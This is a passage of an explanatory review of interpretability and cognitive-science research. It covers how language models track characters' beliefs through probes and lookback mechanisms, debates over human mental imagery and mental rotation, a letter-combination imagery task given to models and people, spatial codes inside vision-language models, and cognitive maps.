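Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activity of the best heads in the probe's direction for "the character believes this and it is false". The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| | Character's belief is true | Character's belief is false | Both versions right |
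|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| with a random push | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| with the belief push | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| with a random push | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| with the belief push | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The direction clearly affects the answers, but DeepSeek hardly got better at telling the two versions of a story apart. It did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, as it would if the push simply favoured outdated information. Mistral improved much more, but it started with a strong bias towards the truth, so a constant push the other way could account for some of the gain.

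### The lookback

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model finds the right belief. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and used short stories. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. The right answer to "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" is "coffee". For the same question about Bob, the prompt's instructions make "unknown" the right answer.

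The mechanism resembles a cloakroom ticket, where one half stays with the coat, the owner keeps the other, and matching the halves retrieves the coat. The model goes through four steps:

1. It labels the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink.
2. The hidden state at "coffee" collects the labels "second character" and "second container" and keeps them together with "second drink".
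3. The hidden state at the end of the prompt collects "second character" and "second container" from the question. Attention matches these with the labels at "coffee" and brings back "second drink".
4. Attention uses "second drink" to find "coffee" again and brings back the word itself.

To test the last two steps, the team ran the model on a second story with the order reversed and new drinks. Suppose Carla first fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with water. The question is the same, but the answer is now "tea". The researchers copied the hidden state at the end of this prompt into the run on the original story, one layer at a time. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so by then the state contains the word.

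Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The lookback account predicts this because the copied state at these layers contains the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

To test the second step, the team swapped the story's two sentences, so that "beer" had the label "second drink" instead of "first drink". When they replaced the original story's hidden states at both drinks, in layers 33 to 38, with those for the same words in the swapped story, the model answered with the other drink. The words hadn't changed, so the labels must have caused the switch. Each test used 80 stories that the model had originally answered correctly.

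Another lookback handles sentences such as "Carla can observe Bob's actions", which make "beer" the right answer to the question of what Carla believes the bottle contains. The team copied hidden states from a story where Carla can observe Bob into one where she can't. Copying them at the sentence about observing changed the model's answer from "unknown" to a drink when done in layers 10 to 23. Copying them at the question worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when the states were copied at both places, as one would expect if the lookback has to match information from the two. The stories have only two characters, too few to determine exactly what information this lookback retrieves.

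Most of these stories test ignorance rather than false belief. Bob doesn't know what is in the cup, but he has no wrong belief about it. The first four steps would also be enough to answer "What did Carla pour into the cup?", which has nothing to do with belief. However, Prakash and colleagues report the same mechanism in the collection of stories that includes Noor's, where characters can be wrong.

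A companion study, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), uses a story with a false belief. Anna paints a cup blue, then Ben paints it red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so she should think the cup is blue. On the lookback account, the sentence about what Carol saw leads attention back to Anna, and from there to "blue". When the researchers changed the text so that Carol saw Ben instead, Qwen2.5-7B's answer changed to match in 99% of cases. This shows that the answer depends on what Carol saw, but the team didn't trace that step inside the model.

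### Beliefs, paintings and yesterday

The main study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), examines whether models handle beliefs separately from other contexts in which something can differ from reality. A cup can be blue in reality and green in a painting, in a dream, yesterday, or according to Alice. Many theories of meaning treat these contexts differently because the contexts follow different logical rules. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed instead that people handle all of them with one operation, which opens a "mental space" and assigns facts to it.

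The researchers gave small open models short texts in which, for example, a cup had one colour in reality and another in a painting. Each text ended by mentioning the cup again without naming a colour. They then searched for a few directions in the hidden state that determine which colour the model gives. Replacing the state's component along those directions with the component from another run should then change the answer as intended. In Qwen2.5-3B, replacing the component along four such directions changed the answer every time. Using a single random direction changed it in 58% of cases, and so did using the average difference between states for the two contexts, so only the directions found by the search controlled the answer reliably.

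Next, they trained eight directions on one kind of context and applied them unchanged to the others: beliefs, paintings, the past, hypotheticals and possibilities. Random sets of eight changed the answer in only 28% to 38% of cases. The transfer index in the table is 0 if the trained directions do no better than random ones in a new context, and 1 if they do as well there as in the context they were trained on.

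| Model | Answers changed, same context | Answers changed, other contexts | Transfer index, with range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 100% | 92% | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 (0.66–0.74) |

The team had decided in advance to count an index of at least 0.7 as one shared mechanism. Qwen and Falcon only just passed, and some of their individual runs fell short. Directions trained on paintings transferred less well than the others. Beliefs were not especially separate from other contexts. Directions trained on the past also worked in 81% to 90% of cases for the future, which wasn't among the original contexts.

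These beliefs were all stated outright, as in "Alice believes the cup is green". In stories like Carol's, the model has to work out the belief from what she saw. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% of these right, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter came last, so it wasn't reliably tracking what she saw. The transfer results therefore concern how the model stores and selects beliefs, not how it works them out.

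The companion study finds that models with 7 or 14 billion parameters select between belief and reality at the question. Given the text "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red. The cup is", models usually answer "red". The researchers took the belief-selecting part of the hidden state from a separate text, in which someone believes that a different object is green, and inserted it at the end of the prompt. The answer changed to "blue", not "green", in every case, so the inserted part selected the believed colour in the prompt and did not carry over the colour from the separate text.

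At the colour word, the directions that control the colour don't distinguish belief from reality. Directions trained to change the answer about Anna's belief changed the answer about reality almost as strongly. Yet a probe at the same word classified the colour as belonging to a belief or to reality with perfect accuracy, so someone who relied on the probe would have looked for the selection in the wrong place.

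Steele and colleagues acknowledge that a search for directions that change an answer can find ones the model doesn't normally use, so they also removed the selecting directions from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on questions about beliefs and from 100% to 2% on questions about reality. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

Even so, the models don't seem to store a single record for every purpose. In another experiment, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. One set of directions always changed the model's answer about the colour but never its answer about the recipient. A different set always changed the answer about the recipient, and also changed the answer about the colour in 32% of cases. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where changing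 the answer about the colour also changed the answer about the recipient about half the time.

### Could the probes be reading the wording?

Critics such as Tomer Ullman have shown that small changes to a false-belief story can make models fail, even when the changes wouldn't affect a person's answer. These critics argue that models succeed by exploiting patterns in familiar tests. A belief probe could also rely on such patterns, for example by detecting the phrase "does not see" or the colour mentioned last.

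This objection partly applies to probes for colours in different contexts. Steele and colleagues could read both the real and the painted colour from the final word "cup" with about 95% accuracy. But when a text described two objects, a probe at the first object's name could read the second object's colours almost as well. The high scores may therefore mostly reflect which colours the text mentions.

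The simplest versions of the objection don't explain the other results. Detecting "does not see" isn't enough to tell whether Noor believes a statement, because the answer also depends on which milk the statement names. Steele and colleagues varied the order of events and included two colours so that models couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour or the only one. Averaged word vectors, the control that reproduced much of the world map, would also fail here, because "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" has the same average as the text with the colours swapped.

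The directions for selecting a belief, trained on "believes", also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the only model in this test. But these phrases all mark a belief in much the same way, and all the studies rely on short texts built from templates. A novel may show that Anna is mistaken only through her actions, and these experiments don't establish that a model would use the same directions there.

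The "beer" result is the hardest to explain by the stories' wording, because neither story supports that answer. But the labels still come from the order of mention, which is also a feature of the text. The experiment shows that the model uses order to connect characters with facts, but not that it has any richer idea of a character.

### Keeping track of views without having one

Researchers often say that a model "takes the perspective" of a character. The experiments support this if it means that the model can tie a fact to the character and retrieve it when a question is about them. Tying facts to a person doesn't require seeing things from that person's point of view, since a court transcript does it by putting a witness's name beside each statement.

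The results on paintings and the past make the stronger reading less plausible. Directions that switch a model to what Alice believes can also switch it to what was true yesterday, even though the past has no point of view. In all these contexts, a fact holds under a qualifier such as "according to Alice" or "in the painting", and the mechanism doesn't require the qualifier to name someone with a mind.

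The Othello model predicts moves for both sides, so the label "mine" refers to black at one token and usually to white at the next. The model learned from random legal moves, so its training didn't favor a win for either side. "Player to move" would be an equally accurate label and wouldn't suggest that the model is one of the players.

The "self" in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper also needs careful interpretation. They interpret the probe for whether a statement is true as reading the model's own belief, but the probe's labels come from the viewpoint of an all-seeing spectator of the story. A model could represent what is true in a story without representing itself as believing it. Distinguishing the two would require cases where the facts differ from what the model has read. Prakash and colleagues warn against taking their mechanism as evidence of conscious reasoning, and Steele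 and colleagues take no position on whether the mechanism they describe amounts to belief.

These experiments also don't test spatial perspective, because the stories state who can observe whom. The model never has to work out a line of sight or rotate a viewpoint. If a story said instead that Carla was standing behind a pillar while Bob filled the bottle, the model would have to infer whether the pillar blocked her view before it could tie the right facts to her.

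## Human mental imagery and the imagery tasks that models solve

A person who reads that Carla stood behind a pillar while Bob filled the bottle may picture the room and notice that the pillar blocks her view. Psychologists call this mental imagery, and most people say they can do it. Language models are now relevant to the long-running debate about whether these images are picture-like, because some models score higher than people on a task that supposedly requires pictures.

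### Rotation, scanning and tacit knowledge

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. The adults pulled one lever if both drawings showed the same object and another if they didn't. In half of the pairs, the second object was a copy of the first, rotated by 0° to 180° in steps of 20°. In the other half, it was a mirror image, like a left glove next to a right one, so the adults couldn't decide by finding a part that only one object had.

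People took about 1 second when the two objects had the same orientation, and 4 to 6 seconds, depending on the person, when they differed by 180°. The time rose linearly with the angle between the objects, as if people were turning them at roughly 60° per second. People took no longer when the objects differed by a rotation in depth, which changes the drawing in complicated ways, than when one drawing was simply rotated on the page. All eight people said they had imagined one object turning until it matched the other.

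The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn found a similar pattern for distance. In his scanning experiments, people memorised a drawing, such as a map of an island, then pictured it and shifted their attention from one landmark to another. They took longer when the landmarks were farther apart on the map. Kosslyn compared a mental image to a display on a screen, which a "mind's eye" inspects. On this account, longer scans take more time because the image itself preserves the distances in the drawing.

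*Perspective-Taking* points out that the debate was more about what these results reveal about the underlying representation than about the results themselves. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, argues that people asked to imagine something simulate what they believe they would see if it were in front of them. They know that a real object can't turn from 0° to 90° without passing through 45°, and that it takes time to cross an island, so they may take longer over larger angles and distances, whatever the format of their representation. Pylyshyn calls this knowledge tacit because people use it without consciously consulting it.

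Pylyshyn illustrates the point with a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, but the order reverses after a certain sequence. An engineer would find nothing in the box's wiring to explain this. The box is sending English words in Morse code, where two short pulses stand for "i" and one for "e", and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent words in another language, the pattern would change even though the wiring stayed the same. Pylyshyn thinks that response times in most imagery experiments likewise reflect what people know about the world.

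His "null hypothesis" is that imagery uses the same representations and processes as other reasoning, and differs only in being about how things look. He admits he doesn't really believe this, but he thinks nobody has yet correctly stated how images differ from other thoughts.

The debate later moved to brain scans. Some areas of the visual cortex have a map-like layout, in which neighbouring points in a scene activate neighbouring groups of cells. If imagining a shape produces activity with a matching layout, the brain contains something close to a literal picture. Pearson and Kosslyn (2015) conclude in *The heterogeneity of mental representation: Ending the imagery debate* that people can use depictive representations as well as propositional ones. This is compatible with people solving many imagery tasks without pictures. The debate continues, because some scanning studies found activity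 in the early visual areas during imagery while others didn't, and researchers still disagree about what those areas contribute.

### What response times can show

A program without any pictures can reproduce Shepard and Metzler's straight line. Suppose it stores an object as a list of points and turns the object 20° at a time by replacing each point (x, y) with

(x cos 20° − y sin 20°, x sin 20° + y cos 20°)

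(For a turn in depth, x and y would be two of the three coordinates.) If each step takes a third of a second and everything else takes 1 second, the total time in seconds is

time = 1 + angle/60

This gives 1 second at 0°, 2 seconds at 60° and 4 seconds at 180°, which is within the range that Shepard and Metzler measured. If the program applied the formula once with the whole angle, every rotation would take the same time. A program that stored the object as a grid of pixels could also redraw it at the new angle in a single step, so using pictures doesn't guarantee that response time rises in a straight line with angle. The response times are evidence that people go through the intermediate orientations, or behave as if they did, but they don't show what format people store the object in.

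Response times are even harder to interpret for a transformer, which passes every token through the same number of layers. It can do more computation for larger angles only by writing more text before answering. A model that worked in steps of 90° and wrote one line for each would produce text whose length increased linearly with the angle, simply because larger angles take more steps.

### People without mental images

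Between 1% and 4% of people report having no conscious mental images, a condition called aphantasia. In the studies that *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* covers, these people were at least as accurate at mental rotation as other people, although several studies found that they took longer. This suggests that mental rotation does not require conscious pictures.

A patient known as MX suddenly lost the ability to picture his wife's face or familiar places. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* compares his response times on a mental rotation task with those of ten similar people. Their times rose with the angle, apart from a dip at 180°. His rose between 0° and 40° and then stayed almost flat up to 160°, but he was just as accurate. He said that he compared the angles in the drawings. The response times suggest that MX used a different method from the others,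 but they don't show what format either method used.

Some researchers think people with aphantasia solve such tasks in other ways, for example by describing the shapes to themselves in words or imagining a movement of the body. Others think they do form images but aren't aware of them. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes evidence on both sides. Liu and Bartolomeo asked people to imagine pairs of things and compare them, such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer. People with aphantasia were as accurate as others but slower, except when comparing spatial layouts. Liu and Bartolomeo suggest that the participants with aphantasia had images without being conscious of them. In another study, one person with aphantasia did as well as others on a memory task that seems to need imagery, but did worse when it required high precision. A method without images may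 have been good enough for the easier versions.

A further explanation is that people have two kinds of imagery, one for how objects look and another for where they are. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* notes that Kosslyn's own theory includes both depictive visual images and spatial images, which he describes as configurations of points in space. People with aphantasia may lack only the visual kind. In *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia*, they reported more difficulty than others in recalling their own past, but no more difficulty in finding their way around. Some patients with brain damage have also lost conscious imagery but kept their spatial reasoning.

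Mentally rotating an arm of cubes mainly requires knowing where the parts are, so a spatial image could be enough. This kind of image is also much more plausible in a language model. The town stored as four numbers has a location but no colour or texture. The same is true of the squares whose coordinates a probe could recover from a model that had read about a walk.

### Building objects out of letters

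In 1989, Finke, Pinker and Farah published a task in which people imagine letters, turn and combine them, and say what the result looks like. Morgan McCarty and Jorge Morales gave a longer version, with 60 items, to people and language models in *Artificial Phantasia*, first released in 2025. They adapted 12 items from the original and invented the other 48. Each item has two to four steps, and the final object should be unrecognisable until the last step.

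Each of 100 people heard recordings of 15 of the items, so that the look of printed letters wouldn't influence them. They could replay the recordings but weren't allowed to draw. The models received the instructions as text.

Many items have more than one good answer. One item asks for two lowercase "o"s side by side, a third "o" on top in the middle and a "v" underneath, and the result could be balloons, a bunch of flowers or an ice cream. McCarty and Morales therefore drew the intended result of each item and asked 376 other people how well the drawing represented various answers, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These raters gave high marks to answers that only named the letters, such as "bd", even when told to mark them down, so McCarty and Morales rated all of the roughly 1,900 valid answers themselves. An answer's final score is the average of the raters' mean and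 the researchers' own.

The table shows some of the results. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model and people were equally good.

| | Mean score | p-value, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 | below .0001 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 | .0004 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 | below .0001 |
| o3 | 3.13 | .0067 |
| People | 2.85 | |
| o3, generating images | 2.77 | .673 |
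| o4-mini | 2.66 | .441 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 | .590 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 | |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 | |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 | |

With many comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so McCarty and Morales divided the usual threshold of .05 by 18, which gives .0028. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro scored significantly higher than people at this threshold. o3 did not, although the paper counts it among the models that did. Gemini's lead of 0.8 points is clear but not enormous, at about half the standard deviation of people's scores (1.51).

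The models may have seen the 12 older items in their training data. Memorization can't easily explain the whole result, though, because the other 48 items were new and no model solved all of the old ones. The models also never gave an answer like "I don't know", whereas people did so 54 times.

### An umbrella in words and coordinates

In one of the original items, the task is to picture a capital "D", rotated 90° to the left, with a capital "J" attached to the bottom centre. The intended answer is an umbrella.

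A list of parts is enough to solve this puzzle. A "D" has a straight line on its left and a curve that bulges to the right. Turning it 90° to the left moves its left side to the bottom and its right side to the top, so it becomes a flat line with a dome above it. A "J" is a vertical line with a hook at its lower end. Attaching it below the middle of the flat line gives a dome on a stick with a hooked handle, which is a fair description of an umbrella.

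Coordinates give the same result more precisely. Let the straight line of the "D" run from (0, −2) to (0, 2), and let its curve reach farthest right at (2, 0). A turn of 90° to the left replaces (x, y) with (−y, x):

(0, −2) becomes (2, 0)

(0, 2) becomes (−2, 0)

(2, 0) becomes (0, 2)

The straight line now runs horizontally from (−2, 0) to (2, 0), and its midpoint is (0, 0). The top of the dome is at (0, 2). The stem of the "J" can run from the midpoint down to (0, −3), with a hook that ends at (−1, −3).

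The arithmetic is no harder than adding up turns in a rotation problem. The last step is different because it requires naming an object from a list of points. A language model could do this by turning the points into words such as "dome", "stick" and "hook", and relying on how often those words occur in descriptions of umbrellas.

In another item, the solver starts with two capital "B"s, mirrors the left one, merges the two vertical lines, and puts a "v" on top. The result is a vertical line with two rounded bumps on each side and two short lines spreading from the top, which looks like a butterfly with antennae. Again, the verbal description is enough to answer without a drawing. Such a description would work less well if the answer depended on exact proportions, or on a shape that emerged only where two letters overlapped. Comparing a model's performance on items of that kind with its performance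 on the butterfly and the umbrella would help show whether it relies on lists of parts.

### Does success require imagery?

McCarty and Morales consider three explanations for the models' success. A model might use descriptions learned entirely from text, descriptions enriched by training on images, or internal pictures. They think the models probably worked by manipulating language, and call this a form of mental imagery that may not be pictorial. This explanation challenges the view that people must use pictures for the task.

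The challenge to the picture view is reasonable, because a task that a description can solve can't prove that anyone used a picture. But by the same reasoning, if the letter task doesn't require imagery, a high score on it isn't evidence that the models have imagery in any format. A definition of imagery broad enough to include working out the umbrella from a list of parts would also include keeping a running total of someone's heading.

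The human results also suggest that the task is a poor test of imagery. Participants rated the vividness of their mental images on a questionnaire, and their ratings didn't predict their scores (correlation = −0.17, p = .09), although vividness should have helped at least somewhat if the task measured imagery. The only participant with the lowest possible vividness came fifth out of 100, though a single person with aphantasia proves little. Of the seven participants with the most vivid images, four came 77th or lower.

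The best models also may not have worked from language alone. They are all closed models that accept images as well as text, and their developers haven't disclosed their training or internal workings. The text-only models, including Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1, scored lower than people, so the study doesn't show that learning from text is enough to do this task well. Qwen 3 VL, which is trained on images, did somewhat better than Qwen 3, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .109).

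The grading also leaves some room for doubt. McCarty and Morales knew the intended answers when they rated, and they gave the rating "completely" noticeably more often than the other raters did. They think their knowledge of the items probably contributed to this. It would favor a group that named the intended object more often over one that assembled the same shape but gave it an unusual name. Comparing only the outside raters' scores would show whether the models' lead depends on this, although those raters scored answers like "bd" too generously.

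Most importantly, nobody examined the models' internal states. With an open model that could do the task, researchers could check whether the hidden states after the instruction to rotate the "D" encode a flat side at the bottom. They could then edit those states to encode a flat side at the top and see whether the model still answered "umbrella". If it did, it may have recognised the combination of "D" and "J" without working out the rotation.

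### Written reasoning as a sheet of paper

OpenAI lets users set how much its reasoning models write before they answer. GPT-5 scored 2.04 at the minimal setting, 2.53 at low, 2.97 at medium and 3.35 at high. The rise from minimal to high is far too large to be due to chance, though the step from medium to high could be.

Written reasoning lets a transformer store intermediate results outside its hidden states. Once the model has written "the flat side is now at the bottom", attention heads can retrieve those words at any later token, so the model can work on the "J" without computing the rotation again. Without this text, it has to do all the steps within a fixed number of layers. Written headings helped some models with viewpoint rotation in the same way.

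The people in this study weren't allowed to draw. They could talk to themselves silently, but they had to remember what they had said. GPT-5 at the high setting had the equivalent of a notepad, which partly confounds the comparison with people. With minimal reasoning, it scored well below them. People's scores with notes would be a fairer baseline for GPT-5's score at the high setting, but the study doesn't establish what those would be.

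The workspace can also contain images. McCarty and Morales had o3 generate an image after every step, using OpenAI's image generator, and consider the images when answering. This lowered its score from 3.13 to 2.77, a significant drop by their threshold for this comparison. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which already scored poorly, showed no significant change.

This may not count against pictures, even though seeing the figure should help if the task is pictorial. Image generators often make mistakes when they have to combine several parts in an exact arrangement, and a wrong drawing could mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly. To test whether bad drawings are the cause, researchers could give o3 accurate drawings after each step except the last. If its score still didn't rise, the problem would be in how the model uses pictures rather than in the generator's drawings.

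### Do models trained on images keep pictures inside?

The best models on the letter task could in principle have used internal pictures, since they are trained on images. In most open vision-language models, a vision encoder divides an image into small patches and computes a vector for each one. An adapter then converts these vectors into input for the language model, often as extra tokens before the text. These vectors are quite picture-like at first, because each corresponds to one patch of the image, but later layers may or may not preserve that correspondence.

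Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, using scatter plots of up to 16 coloured shapes. They used activation patching on three open models, replacing the vectors for the image patches that contained a shape with vectors from a plot where the shape was somewhere else. In the first layer of the encoder, this always changed the model's answer to match the inserted shape. It worked less often in deeper layers, because information about the shape had spread to other patches. The encoder's code thus becomes less like a picture before it reaches the language model.

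Probes could read the shapes' coordinates perfectly from all three encoders. Inside the language models, probe accuracy fell sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and never recovered, stayed fairly high in InternVL3, and rose gradually in LLaMA-3.2 without reaching the encoder's level. McCarty and Morales cite this study as evidence that language models lose pictorial information very early and turn it into a linguistic form. Their conclusion goes well beyond the results, because the sharp loss occurred in only one of the three models and the probes tested coordinates, which a system can store without storing any pictorial detail.

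Other tests found that visual information lasts through much of the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about which regions of an image belong to which objects increased until about layer 15 and then dropped steeply. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that in the later layers of LLaVA 1.5, the hidden state at each image patch came to resemble the vectors of words for the object in that patch. A grid of such states is like a floor plan with "bed" written where the bed is. It preserves the layout but doesn't show what the bed looks like.

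Tartaglini and colleagues also report a result that is harder to explain if models use only lists of coordinates. Supplying the correct coordinates in text helped LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision with most questions about one or a few points. But it made all three models less accurate on questions about overall patterns in plots with 16 to 128 points, such as whether two quantities were correlated. The models may judge such patterns from the image as a whole, or they may just handle long lists of numbers poorly.

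Researchers have worked out part of how models encode the positions of objects when answering simple questions about left and right. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran models on photographs and their mirror images with the same question, and swapped hidden states between the two runs. Swapping the states at the image patches changed the answer only in early layers, while swapping those at the text tokens had more effect in later layers. Swapping only the states at the words for the objects changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. In those layers, the location of a cat in the picture, for example, seems to be stored at the word "cat" in the question.

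To isolate the location code, the team placed many objects at each of the 16 positions of a 4×4 grid and recorded the hidden state at each object's name. They subtracted the object's average state over all positions, then averaged what was left over all objects. Here is a version with two objects, two positions and two numbers per state:

| | On the left | On the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
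| cat | (5, 1) | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
| dog | (3, 7) | (1, 7) | (2, 7) |

Subtracting the averages leaves (1, 0) for both animals on the left and (−1, 0) for both on the right. To move the cat from left to right, we subtract the left code from its state and add the right one:

(5, 1) − (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (3, 1)

This is the state for a cat on the right. In real models the codes are only approximately the same for different objects, but they formed a rough grid like the one in the images when the team plotted them along two directions.

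Kang and colleagues made such edits in eleven models while the models answered questions about real photographs. In the median model, the edits reversed the preference between the right answer and its opposite in just under 65% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The models therefore use the code, although random disturbances also reverse many answers when there are only two choices. The team tested only simple relations and models with up to 14 billion parameters.

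These codes pair an object's name with a point on a grid. They resemble Kosslyn's spatial images more than his visual ones, since the code for "top left" is much the same for a cat and a dog and doesn't include the shape of either. The code also contains little information about depth. In LLaVA 1.5, edits that changed the model's answers about height also changed its answers about what was in front or behind.

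All these models were given an image. The letter task has none, so a model would have to produce the codes from the instructions alone. Kang and colleagues found that the vector for the word "left" is closer to the codes for the left side of an image than to those for the right, so text and images share at least some directions. To test whether a model represents a described "D" much as it represents one in an image, researchers could compare its hidden states when given the text "a capital D rotated 90 degrees to the left" with its states when given an image of that figure. They could then replace the states from the text with those from the image and check whether the model still identified the umbrella.

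## When comparisons with human minds support a claim of understanding

A person and a model can both answer "umbrella" and have very little else in common. A comparison between them is easier to assess when it concerns one of four points:

- information: do both have the relevant facts, such as which of two cities is farther north?
- format: do both hold the facts in the same kind of code, such as a picture, a set of coordinates or a list of statements?
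- use: can both do the same things with the facts, such as plan a detour?
- errors: do both go wrong in the same places?

Two systems that match in information, format, abilities or errors don't necessarily match in the other three. A taxi driver using a paper map of Toronto has much the same information about the streets as a satnav, in a different format. Both can plan a detour, but the driver may misjudge a distance, while the satnav may give a route along a road that closed last week.

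A claim that a model understands something about space depends mostly on how the model uses spatial information, while a claim that it has mental images also depends on the format in which it represents that information. Correct answers look the same whatever process produced them, but errors that models and people share are indirect evidence about how each arrives at its answers.

### Place cells and cognitive maps

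In 1948, the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats learn the layout of a maze, not just the turns that lead to food, and he called this knowledge a cognitive map. Researchers later found neurons in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, that seem to belong to such a map. A place cell fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Other cells respond to the direction of the head or to a nearby wall, and grid cells fire at locations that form a regular grid.

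Suppose three place cells fire when a rat is at 0–40, 30–70 and 60–100 centimetres along a track. If the first two are firing together, the rat is between 30 and 40 centimetres. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku resemble these cells in that each responds to a range of character counts, and the ranges overlap. Such a code would suit any quantity that varies smoothly, and Gatti notes that cells in and around the hippocampus also encode variables that aren't spatial.

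The comparison leaves out how a rat keeps track of its location. As the rat moves, its brain updates an estimate of its position from the movement itself, a process called path integration, and corrects that estimate using sights, smells and touch. The same place cell can fire again when the rat returns by a different route. Haiku computes its count from the text since the last line break. It doesn't move or sense a page, and the text runs in only one direction.

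A system may also contain units that look like place cells without relying on them. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* argues that such units arise in any sufficiently complex system. Its evidence comes from object-recognition networks that processed views of a virtual room from 289 locations. Many units met the usual criteria for place cells, even in networks with random weights. Leaving out the most place-like units barely reduced how well location could be decoded, and leaving out random units had a similar effect. A reviewer objected that the brain may work very differently, so the study can't settle what place cells do in animals. It does show that units resembling place cells are weak evidence of a map in an artificial network.

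Neuroscientists also rely on more than resemblance. Bechtel (2016) describes place-cell research as an effort to find out how the brain constructs and uses its representations of location. The classic behavioural test, Tolman's, is whether an animal can take a shortcut it has never taken before.

Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, adapted this test for AI models. They showed a model a walk through an environment, with detours on the way to a goal, then let it navigate to the goal itself. Text-only models received the surroundings as grids of characters. In other tasks, models had to estimate distances and directions between landmarks or identify the right sketch map. On key tasks of this kind, the models that could process images performed near chance, even when they saw the environment from above. The best models did much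 better on some tests of attention and working memory, especially in text. These scores predate the current generation of models, so they are weak evidence of what the newest ones can do.

An and colleagues draw a similar contrast after examining the internals of much smaller models. They describe the spatial information in these models as fragmented, because it appears when a task's wording makes it accessible and doesn't carry over to other tasks. An animal's cognitive map, by contrast, supports many kinds of spatial computation at once.

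### Coordinates or links?

A cognitive map could consist of coordinates, or of links such as "the bakery is next to the bank". Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models use coordinates or links, although their problems were about family trees, orderings and other relations instead of physical space. They gave 11 open models short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relations the texts didn't state. The larger models usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

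To distinguish the two possibilities, the team used a second text, "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", in which Carol is Alice's sister. From this text, they copied the hidden states for the second relation and Carol's name into the model's run on the original text. If the state at "Carol" contains her position relative to Alice, computed during reading, the model should treat Carol as Alice's sister. If it contains only her link to Beth, the model should combine that with the unchanged link between Alice and Beth and still treat Carol as Alice's granddaughter.

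The models' answers mostly fitted the links. They seem to store the stated relations separately and combine them when a question requires it, which is unlike path integration. Exceptions were most common in family trees, where some answers shifted towards the copied text, so the models may sometimes also work out positions in advance.

The same method would work for a description of a table setting. The original text could be "Left of the plate is the cup. Above the cup is the fork", and the other text could begin with "Right of the plate" instead. Researchers would copy the states for the words "Above" through "fork" from the other text into the original, then ask where the fork is relative to the plate. The answer "above and to the left" would indicate links, and "above and to the right" would indicate coordinates.

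Even if models use associations to represent space too, this wouldn't separate them sharply from people. Gatti cites evidence that human navigators also rely heavily on associations between places, and less on exact distances and angles.

### What people born blind know about colour and space

Colour provides a closer comparison with language models than space does, because people blind from birth have to learn about it from what others tell them. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and can reason about what causes an object's colour. Their judgements of the similarity in meaning between words like "sparkle" and "glimpse" are also almost indistinguishable from those of sighted people, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers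 Born Deaf or Blind*.

*Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of artefacts whose colour has no function. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when asked to sort these foods into groups. They used the same information differently from sighted people, which needn't be a deficit, since someone who can't see colours has little reason to sort by them.

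Brain scans also suggest a difference in format. Blind adults' brains respond differently to "rainbow", which they can't perceive, than to "rain", which they can, or to an abstract word like "freedom". Knowledge acquired through language may therefore have its own format, even when it supports nearly the same judgements as knowledge from perception.

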